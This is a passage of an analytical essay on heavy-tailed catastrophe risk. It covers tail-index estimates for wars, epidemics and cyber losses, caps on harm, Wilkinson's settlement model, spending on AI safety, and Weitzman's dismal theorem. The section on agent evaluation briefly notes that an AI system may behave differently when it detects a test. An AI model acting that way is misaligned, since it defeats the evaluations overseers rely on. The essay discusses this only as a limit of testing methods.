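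Both methods need many extreme events to tell a finite mean from an infinite one. If the tail is a power law, the standard error of ξ is about ξ/√k for the Hill estimator and (1 + ξ)/√k for the generalised Pareto fit, where k is the number of observations above the threshold. Separating ξ = 0.9 from ξ = 1 by two standard errors therefore takes about 400 such observations with the Hill estimator and more than 1,400 with the Pareto fit.

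Choosing the threshold adds an error that these formulas leave out. A low threshold includes ordinary events, which may follow a different pattern, and a high one leaves few events to work with. Chen and Wang describe the standard compromise, which is to plot the estimate against k and look for a flat stretch, usually within the largest 1% to 5% of observations. But some data sets have no flat stretch, and 5% of 72 epidemics is fewer than four.

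### Wars and epidemics

The best evidence for a tail index below 1 comes from wars. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed battle deaths in 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. A power law with a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths well. The tail index is one less than this exponent, or 0.53, and two standard errors higher it would be only 0.67. Because the index is below 1, the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) still uses this estimate of the exponent.

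Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a longer and rougher record: 565 conflicts since AD 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, counting civilians where the sources do. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths and found ξ = 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12. The index is therefore 0.67, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.80. When they drew 100,000 new samples from their list, fewer than 0.5% gave a finite mean. (They do not conclude that expected war deaths are really infinite, since no war can kill more people than there are.)

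A weakness of the longer record is that the size of its largest events depends partly on what historians count as one war. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that the Mongol invasions and the Hundred Years' War are labels for many conflicts spread over generations, and that any rule for splitting them up, such as a limit of 25 years, would be arbitrary. Splitting them would shrink some of the largest events. Drawing new samples from the same list does not test the effect of splitting them.

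Published disputes about war data have mostly been about whether large wars have become rarer since 1945, rather than whether mean harm is finite. Clauset finds that the relative calm since then is well within what chance would produce, and that it would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically significant evidence of a change. With tails this heavy, even a real fall in the risk could go undetected for generations.

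For epidemics, the index itself is in dispute. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the roughly 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people and found ξ = 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. That corresponds to an index of 0.62 and an infinite mean, but the 95% interval for the index runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the mean could also be finite. They randomly changed every death toll by up to 20% and repeated this 10,000 times, and the estimate consistently implied an infinite mean. This tests the effect of errors in the death tolls, but the larger problem is the small number of epidemics.

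Corral reanalysed the same 72 epidemics. A power law fitted to the 43 that killed more than about 33,000 people has an index of 0.34. Raising the threshold to about 360,000 deaths leaves 21 epidemics and gives an index of 0.45, and at the highest thresholds the index exceeds 1. The fitted index would not generally rise like this if the data followed a power law, but it would if they followed a log-normal. A log-normal fits all 72 epidemics well, and a power law fits the 21 largest just as well. But when Corral simulated data from the log-normal, a power law, though the wrong model, also passed the test for the largest 23 or so events on average.

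Cirillo and Taleb also rely on the ratio of the largest death toll to the total. If the mean is finite, this ratio should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but for epidemics it does not. The ratio behaved the same way in Corral's simulations from a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, because 72 observations are too few for the ratio to get close to zero.

The record also has large gaps. It contains one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and eleven since 2008. Corral found ten Spanish epidemics missing from it that each killed more than 10,000 people. Still, Corral does not argue that the tail must be thin, and gives a reason it might not be. In a simple model of contagion, the total number of infections has a power-law tail with index 1/2, and so an infinite mean, if each case causes exactly one new case on average. Large epidemics provoke control measures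 that may push transmission towards that level. The model is highly idealised, but this mechanism could produce an infinite mean, and the data can neither confirm nor rule it out.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) reports an index of 0.71 for the intensity of epidemics between 1600 and 1945, where intensity is deaths per year divided by world population. With about 150 epidemics above the paper's threshold, the formula given earlier implies an interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.98. This does not directly support an infinite mean for total deaths, which also depend on how long an epidemic lasts. If the most intense epidemics tend to be short, total deaths could have a thinner tail than intensity does. The sample also leaves out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, so the result describes a world without modern medicine.

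### Cyber incidents and nuclear accidents

Cyber incidents are far more numerous than wars or epidemics, but estimates of the tail index still fall on both sides of 1. The range of 0.6 to 0.7 that Chen and Wang quote comes partly from *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019), in which Eling and Wirfs took cyber losses from a database of companies' operational losses and modelled the extreme ones separately from the "cyber risks of daily life". In *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (2023), Eling, Ibragimov and Ning compared three databases, including one from the data company Advisen that has 5,789 incidents with a known financial loss and 90,821 with a known number of affected accounts. In most categories they found an index below 1, which implies an infinite mean. The tails were heavier for records and accounts than for financial losses.

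Their results also depend heavily on the threshold. For malicious incidents in the Advisen data, measured by affected accounts, one automatic rule for choosing the threshold gave an index of 0.84 and another gave 1.29. The mean is infinite under the first rule and finite under the second, although this category has almost 39,000 incidents. For incidents caused by negligence, the same two rules gave 0.62 and 0.88.

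Another reason for caution is that Advisen records a financial loss for only about 5% to 10% of incidents. To check whether the sample favours large losses, Eling and colleagues compared incidents before and after US states made firms disclose data breaches, and found no clear pattern. But they also mention a 2021 study by Woods and colleagues in which a gamma distribution, which has a thin tail and a finite mean, fitted better. The index may also be unstable. In their introduction, Eling and colleagues describe the index for malicious incidents as falling, but in their results they describe the index for the financial losses from such incidents as rising slightly.

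For nuclear accidents, Chen and Wang attribute the tail index range of 0.6 to 0.7 to a 2012 study by Hofert and Wüthrich, and report that Sornette and colleagues made similar observations in 2013. Even if the index were 0.65 and the mean infinite, a generalised Pareto fit would need about 90 accidents above its threshold to exclude a finite mean by two standard errors. Severe nuclear accidents are rare, so a sample that large would be hard to obtain.

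### What carries over to AI

There is no record of AI catastrophes, so nobody can estimate a tail index for them directly. Data on other harms show that an index below 1 is plausible for harms that spread or escalate, so a modeller who assumes a thin tail for AI should have a reason for it. But these data don't supply a value for AI, because an index reflects a particular mechanism, such as the way wars draw in more countries. Eling and colleagues suggest that growing storage capacity explains the heavy tail in stolen records, which has no obvious counterpart in an accident with an autonomous system. Cyberattacks carried out with AI are probably the closest match to existing data, but AI may change both the size of the attacks and the quality of the defences.

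Averaging over several reference classes does not solve this problem because, as with the St Petersburg game, even a small chance of an infinite-mean distribution makes the combined mean infinite. The heaviest tail that the analyst takes seriously decides the matter. (Climate economists have developed a related argument about the uncertainty that limited data leave behind.)

Developers can test an AI system many times before they release it, which is not possible with wars or epidemics. But random tests tend to miss the rare failures that may account for most of the expected loss. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with agents that were simple by present standards. One type learned to keep a simulated human body standing, and a typical trained agent fell once in every 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes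 for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent's whole training had taken. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 never failed, so the tests could not rank them.

A system can pass every test and still have a large expected loss. After n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If a system passes 300,000 tests, that limit is one failure in 100,000 uses. If a failure would cost $10 billion, the expected loss could be as high as $100,000 per use, even though the average loss in the tests was zero.

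Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of tests needed by choosing which ones to run. They trained a second model to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. They then tested the final agent mostly on conditions where the model predicted failure was likely, and weighted each result to correct for this selection. For the standing task, this typically found a failure with about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if weaker versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. That assumption seems least safe for a system that has gained a new ability or behaves differently when it detects a test.

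Better sampling also does not measure how severe failures are. Uesato and colleagues counted each episode as a failure or not, so their method estimates only a probability. To estimate expected harm, an analyst must still multiply that probability by the mean severity, which may be infinite. Even a finite mean can depend heavily on outcomes that no test programme would reach. For a Pareto distribution with index 1.5, the worst millionth of outcomes contributes 1% of the mean. With an index of 1.1 it contributes 28%, and a million random tests would probably produce one such outcome or none.

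## Does the finite size of the world remove the problem?

A power law with no upper limit gives some probability to disasters that kill more people than exist. But a real AI catastrophe can kill at most the 8 billion or so people now alive, and it can't destroy more wealth than the world contains. Harm is therefore bounded, so its expectation is finite whatever the tail index.

This simple reply is strong, and it also removes the paradoxes of comparison. With a cap on harm, halving the probability of a catastrophe halves its contribution to expected harm, and a policy that kills one more person in every scenario is worse by exactly one death. If benefits are capped too, expected net harm is also well defined. Such limits are common. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) notes that a firm can't lose more than it is worth, reinsurance contracts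 almost always state a maximum claim, and an earthquake's energy limits the damage it can do. The reply is weaker for quantities such as loss of control, which have no obvious maximum.

### What a cap does to the average

Take a power law that starts at 1, and count every harm above a cap H as H. The mean is then

E[min(X, H)] = 1 + ∫ x^(−a) dx, from 1 to H

This equals 1 + ln H when a = 1 and 2√H − 1 when a = 0.5. The table compares a cap of 8 billion with one a thousand times higher:

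| Tail index | Mean, cap of 8 billion | Mean, cap of 8 trillion | Mean, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 24 | 31 | infinite |
| 0.7 | 3,100 | 24,800 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 179,000 | 5.7 million | infinite |

With a tail index of 1.5, the choice of cap hardly affects the mean. When the index a is below 1, the mean grows roughly as H^(1−a), where H is the cap, so the result depends largely on which cap the analyst chooses.

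Most of the mean comes from outcomes near the cap. With an index of 0.5 and a cap of 8 billion, the chance of reaching the cap is about 1 in 89,000, yet that outcome accounts for half of the mean. Outcomes above 80 million account for 95% of it, although their combined probability is about 1 in 9,000.

The way an analyst imposes the cap matters as well. The table moves all the probability above H to H itself. One could instead discard the outcomes above H and scale up the probabilities of the rest, which for an index of 0.5 and a cap of 8 billion gives a mean of 89,000 instead of 179,000. Taleb and Cirillo prefer a smooth transformation, which gives about 159,000. (They write that discarding the outcomes above H produces a higher mean than their own method. With the same index below 1 and a large cap, their formulas give the opposite result.)

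Chen and Wang accept that the financial world is finite but still defend infinite-mean models of it, mainly because these models often fit the data better. They write that one can always get a finite mean by adding a bound or a thinner tail, but that the results may be "varying or even misleading". The lower rows of the table show how much the results can vary. An analyst who gets an infinite mean can at least see that the average depends on the far tail, whereas a figure of 179,000 looks like an ordinary estimate. But an analyst can't use an infinite mean to decide how much to spend on prevention.

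### Estimating a mean under a known cap

Cirillo and Taleb use the cap to estimate the mean in their study of wars. They first stretch the data so that the cap moves to infinity. A death toll Y, between a lower limit L and the cap H, becomes

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

This barely changes death tolls far below the cap but greatly increases those near it. With a cap of 7.2 billion, the world population at the time, a toll of 73 million (their figure for the Second World War) becomes 73.4 million, while a toll of 7.1 billion becomes about 31 billion. They then fit a generalised Pareto distribution to Z, which has no upper limit and so can have an infinite mean without contradiction. They convert the fitted distribution back into death tolls and calculate the mean, which is finite. They call it the "shadow mean" because it is not directly visible in the data.

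When past death tolls are scaled up to today's population, conflicts that killed more than 145,000 people have a sample average of 17.7 million deaths and a shadow mean of 36.9 million. The shadow mean is 2.9 times the sample average for conflicts above 50,000 deaths and 1.9 times for those above a million.

For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, with deaths capped at 7.7 billion. The sample average is 13.9 million. The shadow mean seems to be miscalculated, because the scale parameter they used already adjusts for the fact that only about a third of the epidemics exceed the threshold. With the scale they fitted to the large epidemics alone, the formula gives a mean of about 57 million for those epidemics. The 20.1 million figure is roughly the average for epidemics of all sizes.

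The shadow mean is a better guide than the sample average because it allows for disasters that the record is too short to contain. But it assumes that the power law continues almost up to the cap, where there are no observations. No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that data can hardly ever distinguish a tail with a remote cap from one with no cap, so the cap has to come from other knowledge.

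For deaths among people now alive, we know the cap well enough. When Cirillo and Taleb raise the cap on war deaths from 7.2 to 9 billion, the shadow mean rises only from 36.9 to 40.4 million. But a cap a thousand times higher would raise it more than tenfold.

Estimates for AI can be even more sensitive to the cap because many forecasters assign a substantial probability directly to the worst outcome. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from artificial general intelligence over the next century. If that meant a 10% chance that everyone dies, this outcome alone would add 800 million expected deaths, and that number would rise in proportion to the cap.

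### The cap when future people count

The cap of 8 billion leaves out everyone who would have lived later if humanity had survived. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, make a cautious estimate of how many people that is. They suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with 10 billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then 10^14, or 100 trillion.

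Including other planets and digital minds raises the figure enormously. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates about 10^30 expected lives, or about 10^28 even on very pessimistic assumptions about expansion into space. In *How big is the cosmic endowment?*, Nick Bostrom estimates that at least 10^58 lives are at stake if the observable universe contains no other civilisations.

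A 1% chance of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 80 million lives if only people now alive count, a trillion on the cautious estimate from Greaves and colleagues, and 10^28 on Newberry's main estimate. All three figures are finite, but their size depends almost entirely on what we assume about the future.

### Wilkinson's settlement model

Wilkinson argues that the expected value of the future may not be finite. In this argument, each possible future has a finite value, but these values have no upper limit, just as the prizes in the St Petersburg game have none. Finite values alone therefore don't provide a cap, which requires a single limit that applies to all possible futures.

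Wilkinson assumes that a life has the same value whenever and wherever someone lives it, and that a future's value is the sum of the values of its lives. After some time t, perhaps a thousand or a billion years ahead, present evidence supports no specific predictions. By then humanity may live in many separate settlements. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant settlements would eventually move apart too fast for even light to travel between them. A disaster in one could then never reach the others.

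Each settlement has a constant chance per year, μ, of dying out and a constant chance per year, λ, of founding a new one. Wilkinson assumes that λ is at least as large as μ. The size of the total value is proportional to the number of settlement-years, which is the combined lifetimes of all the settlements. In the simplest version, the average settlement-year is equally likely to be good or bad.

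Suppose the two rates are equal and we start with one settlement. With probability 1, all the settlements eventually die out, so the total number of settlement-years is finite. But births and deaths balance on average, so the expected number of settlements stays at one forever. Each year therefore adds one expected settlement-year, so the expected total is infinite.

This is essentially the same process as a disease in which each case causes one new case on average, and it has the same tail index, 1/2. Since the exact formula is complicated, Wilkinson replaces it with a simpler distribution that has the same kind of tail, and calls this the Aquila game. Its density is

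p(v) = c / (b + |v|√|v|)

where v is the total value, good or bad, and b and c are positive constants. The curve is symmetrical around zero, like the Cauchy distribution, but its tails are heavier. The good futures and the bad ones both have infinite averages, so the expectation is undefined.

Taken literally, the Aquila game requires the two rates to be exactly equal, which matters more than Wilkinson's discussion suggests. If μ is larger than λ, the expected number of settlement-years is 1/(μ − λ), which is finite. If λ is larger, the settlements have a probability of 1 − μ/λ of never dying out, so the total can be infinite, and Wilkinson sets infinite values aside.

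However, the argument can still hold without μ and λ being exactly equal if their values are uncertain. Suppose an analyst thinks μ exceeds λ but doesn't know by how much, and regards all small gaps as about equally likely. The mean of 1/(μ − λ) is then infinite, for the same reason that 1/U has an infinite mean when U is uniform between 0 and 1.

### Why a small probability is enough

Wilkinson does not need this model to be probable, because even a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of it leaves the overall expectation undefined, as with the Pasadena game. Adding the value of events before t still leaves it undefined, unless that value is strongly anti-correlated with the value of what happens afterwards. If the size of the total were capped at H, a model with probability q could contribute at most qH to the expectation, and an analyst could neglect it once q was small enough.

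The mixture argument affects almost any calculation about AI that counts future people. The net harm of human extinction is the value of the future it prevents, so if that value has no expectation, neither does the harm. The same is true of any policy under which humanity might survive until t. Wilkinson proposes extending expected value theory so that it can rank such options.

One might object that settlement cannot keep growing forever. Wilkinson replies that we do not know this, and that the model doesn't require endless growth, since an infinite total has zero probability in the Aquila game. The second point is correct, but a physical limit on the size of the future would still cap the total and so make the expectation finite. The reply therefore depends on our not knowing that there is such a limit.

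A disaster might also strike every settlement at once, for example through some exotic physical process that makes life impossible everywhere. If this had a fixed chance of happening each year, extra settlements would not protect against it. But Wilkinson points out that such a process may be physically impossible, in which case its chance is zero every year. As long as there is some probability that it is impossible, the Aquila game remains part of the mixture.

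The even odds of a good or a bad future are the least realistic part of the model, and Wilkinson readily drops them. Future people will probably try to make their descendants happy, and they may have the resources to succeed. A skewed version of the game makes good futures more likely than bad ones, but its expectation is still undefined as long as both tails are equally heavy, because the average on each side is infinite even if the odds are 99 to 1. If only the bad side had a finite average, the expected value of the future would be plus infinity, and so would the expected net harm of extinction.

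### Can an analyst rule the model out?

The best case for assuming a limit comes from physics. As Bostrom notes, nothing can travel faster than light and cosmic expansion is accelerating, so our descendants can only ever reach a limited amount of resources. The expansion that isolates Wilkinson's settlements is therefore also a reason to think that their number has a maximum.

A limit on the number of settlements makes the expectation finite, even if there is no limit on how long they last. If there can never be more than K settlements, and each has at least some fixed, independent chance of dying out in any year, then every year there is some minimum chance that all of them die out, so very long survival is exponentially unlikely. But if settlements tend to reproduce faster than they die, the expected total still grows roughly exponentially with K, so an analyst would need to know K precisely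 to get a useful number.

Wilkinson suggests that our descendants might escape this limit by creating new "baby universes". This idea is highly speculative, though some physicists have taken it seriously. The mixture argument works if the idea has any nonzero probability, so the physical reply succeeds only if an analyst can give the idea a probability of exactly zero.

On one theory of rational belief, a person's evidence includes everything they know, and anything that contradicts what they know has zero probability. Wilkinson concedes that this theory may defeat the simpler argument that someone might one day play the Pasadena game, since we may know that nobody will. But Wilkinson thinks it would be "wildly overconfident" to claim to know that humanity will not survive until t.

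That comparison is unfair to the objector, who does not have to predict extinction and only needs to know that the future has some maximum size. This is a much more modest claim, but the relevant physics is so unsettled that it is doubtful that anyone knows it. And if the objector assigns zero probability to a future larger than that maximum, then under the usual rule for updating beliefs, no later discovery could raise that probability.

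A less drastic reply is that arbitrarily large futures are possible but their probability falls quickly with size. If the probability of a total above v fell in proportion to 1/v², every size would remain possible and the mean would be finite. Wilkinson makes a similar point about the Pasadena game, that we can give every outcome some probability without giving every probability distribution some probability. This seems the most promising reply, but its defenders need a reason to exclude the settlement model, which describes a specific mechanism that would make the probability fall more slowly.

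Discounting, which gives less weight to later events, avoids the need to rule anything out. If the weight falls at a rate r per year, the expected number of discounted settlement-years is

1/(r + μ − λ), if r + μ is greater than λ

With equal birth and death rates, this sum is 1/r, or about 33 settlement-years at a discount rate of 3% and 1,000 at 0.1%. The sum would become infinite again if growth permanently outpaced the discount rate. But settlers can't travel faster than light, so in ordinary space the volume they reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any constant positive discount rate eventually outweighs that growth.

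Governments already discount the future. According to Shulman and Thornley, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2% and 3%, and the White House office that reviews regulations asks for 3% and 7%. But at 3%, one death today outweighs 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now.

Greaves and colleagues accept discounting for money, because people will probably be richer later and an extra pound will matter less to them. They reject it for suffering. They argue that someone who could save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years should clearly save the two. Someone who agrees can't use discounting to make the expected harm finite. Anyone who does discount suffering has to choose a rate, and the expected harm then depends on that rate much as it would depend on a cap.

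### Which AI policies depend on future generations?

The remaining reply is to count only people now alive. Doing so still justifies a lot of spending on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. Research on AI safety and governance accounts for up to $10 billion of that. They assume the package would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

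On these assumptions, the package saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, saving them is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost for them alone. The paper's 0.1-point figure is a judgement, not a measurement, but every quantity in the calculation has a limit, and the result does not depend on how many people live in the distant future.

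Whether the longer horizon matters can depend on how else the money could be used. Greaves and colleagues imagine that £1 billion of grants reduces the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome by 0.001%. With 10^14 future people at stake, a £10,000 donation does as much good as saving 10,000 lives. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, and the catastrophe would kill them all, the same donation saves 0.8 lives. That is still far cheaper per life than the US government's threshold, but worse than the roughly four lives per £10,000 that Greaves and colleagues attribute to the best global health charities. A government that uses the official threshold can therefore ignore the dispute about future people, but a donor choosing between AI safety and global health can't.

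Other policies make sense mainly for the sake of future generations. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges, which would help civilisation recover after a disaster but do little for most people now alive. Someone who counts future people fully might also support paying researchers large salaries not to develop technologies that pose only tiny risks, or building self-sustaining underground colonies. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could maintain a policy that imposed such burdens on its citizens, and that governments should fund refuges only as far as present people are willing to pay for them.

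The timing of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a harder case. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only existing people, but measures outcomes in years of life instead of deaths. Without superintelligence, these people have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well and medicine stops ageing, they might have 1,400. On these figures, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

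The result depends heavily on how much those extra centuries count. With future years discounted at 3% and a risk of death that is constant over time in each case, the 40 years become about 18 and the 1,400 become about 33, and the acceptable risk falls to about 44%. Without discounting, considering only existing people doesn't guarantee a finite answer, because there is no fixed limit on how long each of them might live. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that expected remaining lifespan may be infinite, with or without superintelligence, if more exotic possibilities are included.

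Counting future generations could reverse the advice about timing. Every year of delay means more people now alive die from age and disease, but humanity loses little over the very long run from a delay of decades if it makes extinction less likely. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can be optimal from that point of view. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a warning that the paper leaves this perspective out and that an overall judgement would need to consider it.

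## What did climate economists conclude from the same problem?

Economists usually measure a catastrophe by the consumption it destroys. Expected harm can still be infinite even though nobody can lose more than all their consumption, because the standard utility function makes harm grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Martin Weitzman used this fact to derive what he called the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Economists spent several years arguing about what, if anything, the theorem implies for policy.

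### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1, and future consumption, after all climate damage, is C. People value consumption according to a utility function with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

The coefficient η sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At consumption level C, one more unit adds C^(−η) to utility, an amount economists call marginal utility. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone with half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone with a hundredth of it.

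Weitzman asks how much present consumption we should give up for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future. The answer is

E[M] = β · E[C^(−η)]

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future utility. The harm function here is C^(−η), and the expectation is finite only if very low consumption is improbable enough.

The uncertain quantity is Y = ln C, the growth of consumption between the two periods. In terms of Y, marginal utility is e^(−ηY), so it rises exponentially as Y falls. If Y has a normal distribution with mean 0 and a known standard deviation s, then

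E[M] = β · e^(η²s²/2)

With η = 2 and β = 1, this is 1.65 for s = 0.5, 7.4 for s = 1 and 2,981 for s = 2. It is finite but rises extremely fast with s.

Nobody knows s, however. In the model, we learn about it from n observations of Y, which loosely represent the findings of n scientific and economic studies. Before we see them, our beliefs about s have a density proportional to s^(−k). Weitzman chose this form because it does not depend on the unit of measurement, which seems reasonable to require if we initially know nothing about s. After n observations, the density at large values of s falls as s^(−(n+k)).

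To predict Y, we average the normal distributions for all possible values of s, weighted by these beliefs. The result is a Student-t distribution, whose density is proportional to

(1 + y²/(nv))^(−(n+k)/2)

where v is the average squared observation. It looks much like a bell curve, but for very low y it falls only as a power of |y|. Marginal utility grows exponentially in the same direction, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. E[M] is therefore infinite for every η above zero.

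Weitzman shows that the same thing happens with distributions other than the normal, including ones that would limit the possible losses if we knew s, because s itself has no upper limit.

### How much more data helps

Each new observation raises the exponent n + k by one, but an exponential eventually outgrows even a power law with an exponent of 1,000. The power-law test leads to the same conclusion, because the probability that 1/C exceeds x falls as a power of ln x. This is slower than any power of x, so the tail index of 1/C is effectively zero however large n is.

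More data does move the problem to lower levels of consumption. Suppose that η = 2, k = 1 and v = 0.25. As consumption C falls, its contribution to the integral shrinks until C reaches e^(−n/2), where n is the number of observations, and then grows without limit. This turning point is at 8% of present consumption with 5 observations, 0.7% with 10, and about a hundred-billionth with 50, which is far less than anyone could survive on.

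Weitzman therefore adds a lower limit D on consumption, a starvation level below which people die, and gives death a utility of zero. The limit depends on a parameter λ, which resembles the "value of a statistical life" that governments use in safety regulation. It is the extra consumption that people require for bearing a small risk of death, divided by that risk. With λ = 100, someone would accept an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 in return for 1% more consumption. If η is above 1, this implies

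D = [1 + (η−1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

which is 1/(1 + λ) when η = 2. Weitzman takes 100 as a rough value of λ for an individual life, so D is about 0.01. For the survival of civilisation λ should presumably be much higher, and λ = 1,000 gives a limit of about 0.001. In its final form the theorem states that, for any n and k, E[M] goes to infinity as λ does.

The table shows E[M] for the same example, with β = 1:

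| Observations | Floor of 0.01 | Floor of 0.001 | Floor of 0.0001 | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 33 | 620 | infinite |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 50 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | infinite |

With 50 observations, the choice of floor makes no visible difference, and the answer is close to the 1.65 we would get if we knew s, but with 5 observations, the floor determines the answer. Weitzman also says that ordinary analysis works when n + k is large relative to λ. The theorem is a practical problem only if we know as little as in the first row, and Weitzman claims that we know that little about extreme climate change.

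Weitzman also calculates how much of their consumption people should be willing to give up to avoid a life-ending catastrophe with a probability of 0.005. The answer is about 83% if λ is 1,000. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. But this example has only two outcomes and no fat tail, so it shows the importance of λ, not of the tail.

It is hard to see how anyone could measure λ for a civilisation. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, Frank (2017) asks whether it should be the sum of the values of the lives involved, and whether those values can legitimately be inferred from how people behave towards everyday risks. Frank also reports a study in which Simon Dietz (2011) limited losses to 99% of consumption instead of choosing λ. With carbon dioxide stabilised at 550 parts per million, the average damage from one more tonne was $378 or $224, depending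 on the discount rate and risk aversion. The US government got about $43 from the same model, though with higher discount rates. The tail therefore matters a great deal, but it does not make discounting irrelevant, although Weitzman's more sweeping remarks suggest it could.

### How special are the conditions?

William Nordhaus, who built the widely used climate-economy model DICE, argues that the theorem needs an unusual combination of assumptions. Utility must fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption must also shrink slowly enough. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) illustrates this with a simpler model in which 1/C has a Pareto tail. In that model, expected marginal utility is finite as long as η is below the tail index.

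To estimate that index, Nordhaus collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15% the index is 4.2, comfortably above the usual values of η. But for falls of more than 70% it is only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and for the 30 largest disasters in a related sample it is 2.3, with a standard error of 0.43. An index below 2 is within two standard errors of both estimates, and would make expected marginal utility infinite for η = 2. (Nordhaus writes that an index of 3 would require an η of at least 4. The correct threshold is 3, because the exponent of the density near zero consumption is one less than the index.)

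Even a precise estimate would be of limited use, because these were national disasters and the rest of the world could still trade with the country and send aid. A global collapse might have a heavier tail.

Nordhaus also objects that scientists learn about the climate from physics and ice cores, as well as by drawing observations from an unknown distribution. He uses 400,000 years of Antarctic data to derive an upper limit of roughly 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. This limit would remove the fat tail in temperature.

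Weitzman had anticipated this reply. A limit on temperature does not limit the loss of welfare, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. In the standard damage function, 10°C of warming reduces output by 19%. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, points out that this is the same as growing by 1.9% a year instead of 2% for two centuries. Yet with 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill people after about six hours' exposure. The standard function seems clearly wrong at such temperatures, but that does not tell us what to replace it with.

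The prior is another weak point. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sees no good argument that s^(−k) is the right way to express ignorance about the growth of consumption. The principle of maximum entropy, a common alternative, gives an exponential prior, which Millner writes would produce a thin tail. But when growth is normally distributed, expected marginal utility averaged over s is still infinite, because for a given s it grows as e^(η²s²/2), faster than any exponential prior declines. To make the average finite, the prior would have to fall at least about as fast as a bell curve, and the modeller would need a reason to be that confident.

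In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, McKitrick argues that ln C is a poor approximation to the percentage change in consumption when the change is large, and that using the exact change gives ordinary answers. But Weitzman defines Y as ln C, so there is no approximation to correct. McKitrick's answers are finite because the calculations use a uniform distribution that stops short of a total loss. If the worst case is a 95% loss, an extra unit of consumption in the future is worth 13% of a unit today. If the worst case is a 99.9% loss, the same formula gives a value 50 times higher.

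Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, take the infinite answer as a sign that the utility function and the distribution are incompatible. They replace CRRA utility with functions that give finite answers even under heavy tails, and solve a simplified version of DICE. The optimal policies they find are finite and change little when the inputs change modestly. They also find that greater uncertainty leads to more investment but less spending on cutting emissions, the opposite of what Weitzman's work might suggest. Their approach works, but the difficulty is now in choosing the utility function.

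### Infinite at the margin, finite in total

E[M] is the price of the first tiny unit we transfer to the future. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange (2009), and separately Larry Karp (2009), pointed out that an infinite price for this unit does not mean we should transfer everything. Once we set aside a positive amount for the future, future consumption can't fall below that amount, so marginal utility is finite.

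For example, suppose future consumption has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being zero and otherwise equals today's. With η = 2, expected marginal utility is infinite. But if we can store consumption safely and give the future full weight, the best amount to store is only 2.9% of what we have. If the chance is one in a million, the best amount is 0.6%. Millner proves that such an optimum exists under mild conditions and reports Karp's finding that the optimum is about as sensitive to the discount rate as to the probability of catastrophe.

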